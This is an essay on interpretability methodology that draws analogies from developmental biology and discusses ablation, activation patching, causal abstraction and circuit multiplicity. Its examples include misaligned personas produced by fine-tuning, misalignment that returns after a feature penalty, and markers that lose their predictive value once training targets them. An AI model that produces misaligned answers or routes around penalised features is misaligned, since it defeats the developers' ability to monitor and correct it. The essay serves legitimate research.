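Geneticists study what a gene does by disabling it. A *knockout* animal usually lacks the gene from the start of its development, much like a network trained with a structure blocked. Other methods switch the gene off after the animal has developed normally, which is more like ablating part of a trained model.

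Some knockout animals look normal because other genes compensate. In a hypothetical example, genes A and B can both make a protein that the heart needs, but B stays inactive as long as A works. Knocking out A activates B, and the heart develops normally. A biologist might conclude that A is unimportant, although A normally makes all of the protein. Switching A off in an adult could still damage the heart if B responds too slowly. Knocking out both genes would reveal that B had been compensating.

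The misalignment that returned in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's longer runs, despite their penalty, looks like compensation of this kind. Penalising the replacement features as well corresponds to knocking out both genes. A null result from ablating a finished model may likewise mean only that another component has taken over.

The method of removing a cell also affects how the remaining cell develops. In 1888, Wilhelm Roux killed one of the first two cells of a frog embryo with a hot needle, and the surviving cell formed half an embryo. A few years later, Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of sea urchin embryos, and each could grow into a complete but smaller larva. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Developmental Biology* (2015), Roux thought that dividing cells receive different inherited elements, while Driesch thought that each cell keeps its full potential.

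But Roux had left the dead cell attached. Later experimenters removed one frog cell and found that the other could form a whole embryo. Setting an attention head's output to zero creates a similar problem, because the rest of the network still runs but on an unusual input. Replacing the output with its average may give a different result.

### Disputes about causes in biology

Biologists and philosophers also disagree about what counts as a cause between genes and the adult organism. Proponents of *developmental systems theory* see genes as a resource that the developing organism draws on, and deny that the genome directs development. They attribute much of development to the way cells organise themselves. Mitchell and Cheney find this view "decidedly vague".

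Developmental biology's emphasis on interaction is still useful for thinking about training. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, for instance, the effects of the data and the training method depend on each other, so there is no general answer to how much of the misalignment is due to each.

Mitchell and Cheney also repeat Keller's 1999 distinction between two meanings of "program". A *developmental program* is the regular series of steps an embryo goes through, and a *genetic program* is a proposed explanation for those steps. Using one word for both can make a description look like a cause, and explanations that appeal to "the Assistant" carry the same risk.

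Waddington's landscape is also hard to classify. *Marr's three levels for embryonic development* (2025) treats theories based on information, on landscapes and on gene networks as distinct but complementary. If that is right, the landscape may not be a separate step between genes and a cell's fate. An experimenter can hold it fixed only by acting on the genes and signals that shape it. A protein is a better candidate mediator, because an experimenter can block it directly.

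Even among proteins, the order of causes can change over time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of how a fruit fly embryo forms its segments, the protein Engrailed starts a process that leads cells to make a second protein, Hedgehog, which activates the gene for a third, Wingless. Wingless then keeps the genes for both Engrailed and Hedgehog active. Once this loop exists, each protein is both a cause and an effect of the others. Training has a similar loop, because a structure that forms in the network changes which errors remain, and therefore what the network learns from later data.

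The same form can also have different causes. In branching organs, such as lungs and kidneys, a sheet of cells may fold because its cells narrow at one end, because one sheet grows faster than another, or because pressure makes the sheet buckle. The finished shape may not reveal which of these happened, just as correct answers on the training strings didn't reveal which rule a bracket model had learned.

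### Which analogies led to experiments

The comparison with gene activity has been the most useful in practice. Wang and colleagues borrowed from embryology the idea of plotting susceptibilities with UMAP, and they found the spacing fin in the resulting plot. Wang and Murfet then edited the training text to stunt that fin and grow another. Wang and colleagues also make a more ambitious, untested conjecture that changes in their plots reflect specific changes in the geometry of the loss. This follows the mathematician René Thom, who explained stages of embryonic development by changes in geometry.

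Waddington's landscape had a smaller role. Hoogland and colleagues cite it as motivation, but their method of dividing training into stages comes from Bayesian theory. Saphra's evolutionary approach fits the BERT experiment well, because both treat training history as part of the explanation. But the hypothesis that syntactic attention helps a model learn grammar doesn't depend on any comparison with evolution.

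The morphogen analogy is so far mainly an illustration. The patterning equation comes from physics, and Wang and Murfet offer a comparison from physics that fits it more closely. Physicists can use weak laser pulses to find out what a molecule responds to, then use strong pulses to drive the same response. Both analogies give a reason to measure susceptibilities before changing the data, but only the morphogen analogy gives a reason to expect a right moment for the change. An experiment on timing would therefore show whether the morphogen analogy adds anything.

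The genomic code clarifies what a compressed description can leave out, but Mitchell and Cheney apply it to organisms and derive no test for language models. Knockouts suggest a more practical experiment, in which researchers could block a structure from the start in some training runs and only after it has formed in others, then look for components that become active in its place. The image-classifier study varied the timing this way, but a test for compensation would also need to identify the replacement components and block them.

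## Whether ablation shows causes or only descriptions

Ablating an attention head follows the same reasoning as knocking out a gene. Researchers change one thing, see what else changes, and conclude that the first change caused the second. Critics accept the measurements but argue that an ablation may only show how a damaged network behaves, and that a "circuit" or a "persona direction" may be one convenient description among many.

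### The interventionist account

The philosopher James Woodward defended this kind of reasoning in 2003. On his *interventionist* account, X is a cause of Y if some way of changing X would change Y, as long as the change doesn't reach Y by a route that bypasses X. Geiger, Harding and Icard take a similar approach to neural networks in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They add that a causal explanation should let us work out what would have happened if things had been different, and give us some control over the outcome.

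Many of the structures in the earlier experiments are causes by this standard. For example, adding a persona direction to an ordinary Qwen model produced misaligned answers, while adding random vectors of the same length did not. A direction can be a cause even though it is less basic than the weights, because the standard requires only that changing it makes a difference.

Interventionists argue that a coarse variable can be a better cause than a fine one when the details make no difference. This is their reply to the objection that the weights already determine everything and leave nothing for a coarser structure to explain. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. Saying that it pecked because the card was scarlet wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a crimson one, so it is better to say that it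 pecked because the card was red. Similarly, induction heads form in different places in different training runs, but the presence of an induction circuit explains why all of these models copy repeated text. A list of one model's weights doesn't show what the models have in common.

A variable can also be too coarse. Total cholesterol combines several kinds of cholesterol that relate differently to heart disease, so we can't say what raising it by 10% would do until we know which kind rises. "The misaligned persona" may have the same problem in GPT-4o, where different persona features led to different kinds of bad answers.

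### Causal abstraction and a worked example

*Causal abstraction* is a formal test of whether a coarse description gets the effects of interventions right. It compares a network *L* with a simpler algorithm *H*. One map, *τ*, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and another, *ω*, translates interventions. *H* is an abstraction of *L* if, for every intervention *i* that *ω* covers:

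*τ*(result of running *L* with *i*) = result of running *H* with *ω*(*i*)

A simplified version of an example from Geiger and colleagues shows how this works. A network receives four digits, each 0 or 1, and has to say whether the two pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching digits or both contain different ones. Two algorithms would do:

- *Neighbours*: compare the first digit with the second and the third with the fourth, then check whether the two results agree.
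- *Crossed*: compare the first digit with the third and the second with the fourth, then check whether the two results agree.

They give the same answer on all 16 possible inputs, so the network's ordinary behaviour can't reveal which one it uses. Inside the network, two hidden units receive the first pair and compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). Two more do the same for the second pair. An experimenter runs the network on two inputs, then repeats run A with the first two units set to their values from run B:

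| | Digits | Units for first pair | Units for second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Alike |
| Run B | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Alike |
| Run A with units from run B | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | Not alike |

The neighbours algorithm predicts the last answer, because the first pair now counts as different and the second as matching. If the swapped units had held the crossed algorithm's first comparison, the swap would have changed nothing, because the first and third digits differ in both runs. The intervention therefore distinguishes two algorithms that no test of ordinary behaviour could tell apart.

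This swap is an *interchange intervention*, another name for activation patching. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, a network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still score below 100% on this measure.

Trained networks are harder to match to an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on a similar task with richer inputs, where no set of individual units matched the algorithm's variables. Researchers found a match only after they rotated the activation space, which let them look at weighted mixtures of units. Deciding how much rotating, stretching and bending to allow is a serious problem for the method.

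### Activations the model never produces

Ablation can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. If an attention head's output is never close to zero, later layers have not been trained on a zero output from that head. The errors they make when ablation sets it to zero may therefore be poor evidence of what the head normally does.

The choice of replacement value can greatly change the result. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Xi Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model GPT-2 performs *indirect object identification*, the task in which a model has to work out that John gave the drink to Mary. They used ACDC, a program that deletes the connections with the least effect on a model's output. With the same deletion threshold, the circuits that remained averaged 353 connections when ACDC replaced deleted signals with values from another prompt, and 2,195 when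 it replaced them with zeros.

The usual remedy is to use only values that the component takes on real inputs, as interchange interventions do. This makes each value normal, but the combination may still be strange, as when one head's output comes from a story about Mary and the others' from a story about Alice. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) divides departures from natural states into harmless ones, which have no effect on behaviour, and pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways.

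Ablation unavoidably puts a model in somewhat unnatural states. If two components always rise and fall together, the only way to tell which one matters is to create a state in which they don't. The objection that these states are unnatural is therefore a good reason to repeat an ablation with several replacement values, but not to give up on ablation.

### Components that take over

Ablation can also miss a cause when other parts of the model compensate for the ablated one. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 has backup heads that stay largely inactive on the Mary-and-John task until an experimenter ablates the heads that normally supply the name. McGrath and colleagues later described similar compensation in other models and called it the *hydra effect*.

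Chen and colleagues show how misleading single ablations can be. They found three connections that, with everything else in GPT-2 switched off, were enough for 86.7% accuracy on the task. They then removed these connections from the full model:

| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

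Someone who tested the connections one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Guessing between the two names would give about 50%, and removing two connections lowers the score below that. The model then chooses the wrong name more often than the right one, so the removal does more than take away the information it needs to answer.

Compensation by backup components weakens only null results. If ablating a component changes the behaviour and equally large random ablations don't, the possibility of backups is no reason to doubt the effect. Interventionism also allows an experimenter to disable the backups, as in a double gene knockout. In a network, the experimenter can stop the other attention heads from compensating by holding them at their values from an ordinary run while ablating one, though this creates another unusual combination of activations.

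This doesn't help when the compensation develops during training, as it seems to have done in the longer runs with the feature penalty.

### Dormant routes

An intervention may change the behaviour as predicted and still give a false picture of how the network produces it. Makelov and colleagues describe how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). The small network below follows the same plan as theirs. It has three hidden units and should output its input *x*:

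- Unit 1 equals *x*, but nothing reads it.
- Unit 2 is always 0, although the output would respond to it.
- Unit 3 equals *x*, and the output reads it.

output = 2 × unit 2 + unit 3

All of the work goes through unit 3. Suppose an experimenter suspects the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally, and patches it from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
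|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run, *x* = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary run, *x* = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| *x* = 1, direction patched from *x* = 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| *x* = 5, direction projected out | 2.5 | −2.5 | 5 | 0 |

The patch changes the output from 1 to 5, just as it would if the direction carried *x*. This happens because unit 1 varies with *x*, and patching along the combined direction transfers part of that variation to unit 2, which is normally inactive. Ablation is misleading too, because projecting out the direction makes unit 2 negative, which cancels unit 3's contribution and reduces the output to zero. To an experimenter who ran both tests, the direction would seem sufficient and necessary, though the network never uses it.

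Makelov and colleagues suggest checking for this by removing the part of the direction that nothing reads and patching along what is left. Here, only unit 2 is left, and it is 0 in both runs, so the patch does nothing, which exposes the illusion. They also compare how much each part of the direction varies across real inputs, since a dormant part should hardly vary.

The illusion occurs in real models too. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, patching one direction in an MLP in the 2023 study lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole MLP raised it by 8%. However, patching a direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated also had a larger effect than patching its whole component. Such a mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't prove an illusion. Keeping the edit small doesn't rule out an illusion either, because an edit no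 larger than the natural difference between two inputs can still activate a dormant pathway.

Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful. According to Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Wu's group argued in part that an explanation has met its practical goals if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people manipulate it. That is a fair defence of steering as a tool, but it doesn't establish whether fine-tuning works through the same direction, because steering could produce misaligned answers by a route that fine-tuning never uses.

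Blocking a direction during training is less prone to this illusion. In the concept-ablation experiments, for example, the researchers removed the projection before testing, so the finished model ran without intervention. The projection could have opened a dormant route that distorted what the model learned, but that route couldn't directly suppress the model's answers during the test.

### Locating a fact and editing it

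Researchers might expect that the easiest way to change a fact in a model is to edit the weights where it is stored. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced *causal tracing* to find such places. They scrambled a model's input at the name of a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, so that the model could no longer correctly complete a sentence about it. They then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring MLP activations had the strongest effect in the middle layers, and editing an MLP there changed the model's answers.

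In 2023, Hase and colleagues compared causal tracing with editing across layers and found that the layers with the strongest tracing effects were not reliably the best ones to edit. Edits to other layers often worked just as well or better. Successful editing was therefore poor evidence that tracing had found where a fact was stored.

Tracing measures which activations carry information about the fact in the existing model, while editing tests whether a change to the weights can override the answer. An edit can therefore work in layers other than those tracing identifies. This mismatch doesn't refute the tracing result, but it means that neither result can substitute for the other. Nadaf found a similar mismatch when attempts to remove a persona by editing weights failed, even though the persona's direction had a strong effect on activations.

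In 2024, Guo and colleagues reported that edits to the components that look up a fact held up better across question formats, and were harder to reverse by retraining, than edits to components chosen by other methods. Knowing where to edit may therefore help after all, if the location comes from an account of the mechanism and the edit is tested on more than whether the answer changes.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

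Different circuits in the same model may pass the usual tests equally well. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for a circuit that performs the Mary-and-John task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, about 4% of all the distinct connections in the two circuits. Each scored 100% with the rest of the model switched off. The researchers also found pairs with little overlap on eight other benchmarks. They regard the circuits as causally relevant, but conclude that researchers should stop speaking of *the* mechanism behind a behaviour.

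They also claim that the alternative circuits are all active while the model runs normally, but their figures leave room for doubt. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, although the remaining network still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. Either the 96 connections the two circuits share are essential, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit. In both cases, showing that a circuit works with everything else set to zero doesn't show that the intact model relies on it, because the model never normally runs in that state.

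The circuits may also share a common core, since the 11 connections shared by 20 of them scored over 90% by themselves. But when Chen and colleagues treated the task's two word orders separately, they found good circuits that avoided the three most important connections. The core may therefore be essential only to a circuit that has to handle both word orders.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give the best reply to this objection in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits for copying repeated sequences from five Pythia models, using words that were common or rare in the training data. Circuits found with one group of words also worked on the others, even though the circuits looked specialised, with larger ones for rare words. In all but the smallest model, a core shared across most groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between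 common and rare words also left the computation intact.

To check that their tests could detect a difference in mechanism, Makou and colleagues trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. Direct ablations showed that the two rules used different components in six models, and the same method for comparing circuits detected the difference in all six. On this evidence, different lists of connections can describe the same mechanism. Researchers can therefore still claim that a model has a copying mechanism, but not that a particular list of 400 connections is that mechanism.

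Many studies name the specific connections in a circuit but, when they test it, keep every outgoing connection from its components. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Méloux and colleagues raise a harder problem, in which the rival explanations describe different algorithms. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly. On average, each of these circuits could be read as a series of logic gates in 536 consistent ways. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each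 of the two.

It isn't clear how far this applies to language models. Méloux and colleagues found that the number of explanations rose steeply with the size of the network but fell as they trained it on more tasks at once, up to four. Language models are far larger and do far more tasks, so the first trend would give them more explanations and the second would give them fewer.

Stricter criteria rule out some of the rival explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish explanations that match a model's outputs from explanations whose intermediate steps also match its activations, layer by layer. They argue that a model has only one ideal explanation of the second kind. Many of the 85 XOR circuits might fail that standard, but the 159 matches had already passed a test of intermediate steps, so such a test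 doesn't guarantee a single explanation in practice.

### Maps that do the work themselves

A more general weakness of causal abstraction comes from the map between network and algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that suitable activations in each layer can produce any output.

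The result follows from these two assumptions. If the activations identify the input, a complex enough map can compute the value of any variable in any algorithm. If suitable activations can produce any output, the map can also select activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. The map then does the computation, and the network only has to store the input and produce the output.

Sutter and colleagues show that such maps can be learned. They used a second neural network as the map and matched an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task to Pythia models with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, even when the models' weights were still random and the models couldn't do the task. Maps for random networks reached over 80% on the task of comparing two pairs.

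One reply is to allow only simple maps. Linear maps, such as rotations, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-weight Pythia model, and their accuracy roughly tracked the model's own during training. Most of the structures in the earlier experiments are even simpler, consisting of one head, one direction or a few features, with no learned map that could perform the task. The theorem therefore does little to undermine those results, but it matters more for a claim that a model "implements" a character or an algorithm when nobody has said in advance what counts as a match.

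Nobody has shown that networks must store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks whose representations of sequences are clearly non-linear, so a linear test could miss real structure. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view in the Pythia case but admit that they can't formally justify it. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task.

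Testing the map on new material is a better safeguard, because it should expose a map that has memorised how to get the right answers instead of capturing how the model works. Sutter and colleagues trained a complex map with one set of names, and it failed when they tested it with another. An untrained network is also a useful control, since any match found there must come from the map.

### Whether prediction is enough

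Some researchers would set much of this dispute aside. On the pragmatic view that Méloux and colleagues discuss, an explanation doesn't have to be the only correct one if it serves its purpose, such as predicting or controlling a model's behaviour. Similarly, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but give the same predictions.

A marker can predict behaviour as well as a mediator can. For example, the early rise of the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o is a useful warning whether or not the feature mediates the effect. In the bracket experiments, some attention patterns helped predict which rule a model had learned even though the model didn't use those patterns to apply the rule.

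The difference between a cause and a marker matters once someone acts on the marker. If developers penalise a marker during training, the model may learn the same behaviour without it, and the marker will no longer predict that behaviour. A marker can also stop being predictive when conditions change, because the correlation depends on whatever produces both the marker and the behaviour. A predictive marker is therefore enough for monitoring if nobody trains against it and conditions are similar to those in which researchers tested it, but developers need evidence of a cause to choose what to suppress.

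### What only training can show

The opposite extreme is the view that only interventions during training support claims about data. A good argument for this view is that every ablation gives the same result in two models with identical weights, even if their training data differed, so ablations can't show which data produced the structure.

Adding an experiment on the data doesn't fully solve the problem. Researchers might show that bad examples strengthen a feature, and separately that the feature can produce misaligned answers. Both findings could be true even if most of the data's effect on the answers doesn't go through the feature. For example, the data could strengthen the feature only on medical prompts, while the misaligned answers depend on its activity on other prompts. Using data as an instrument, as in the work on induction heads, has the same limitation.

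Ablation is still more useful than the strict view implies. A successful ablation with good controls establishes part of the causal chain from training data to behaviour, and it takes little compute, so it can help researchers choose which structures to put through a blocking test. Training interventions also have problems similar to those above, since a penalty may suppress more than its target and training may build a substitute.

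Trying blocking tests on a network whose mechanism is already known would help show how reliable they are. *Interchange intervention training*, a method described in the Stanford AI Lab post, could produce such a network. The network learns to answer ordinary inputs correctly and, when some of its internal values are replaced with values from another run, to give the answer that a chosen algorithm predicts. In the adding example, it would learn to output 14 when the hidden unit receives the value 9 from another run. Researchers could install a mediator this way, continue training on new data that should act through it, and check whether their blocking test detects its role.

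### What a convincing demonstration would report

Each of these requirements answers one of the problems above:

1. Results with several replacement values, including values from real inputs, and a measure of how unusual the altered activations are.
2. The effect of ablating likely backups together with the structure, especially if ablating the structure alone does nothing.
3. For a direction, the effect that remains after removing the part that later components don't read, and how much the rest varies on ordinary inputs.
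4. Separate evidence for each claim about location, so that a successful edit doesn't stand in for evidence that the model normally uses that place.
5. The results of repeated searches for the structure, with tests of whether the alternatives work on each other's inputs.
6. The kinds of map allowed between network and explanation, chosen in advance, with scores on an untrained network and on new inputs.
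7. Whether the claim is about prediction or causation and, if it is only about prediction, how well it holds under new training conditions.
8. For a claim about data, a blocking test with good and bad data, a comparable random block, a check that the model still learned the narrow task, and a final test with the block removed.
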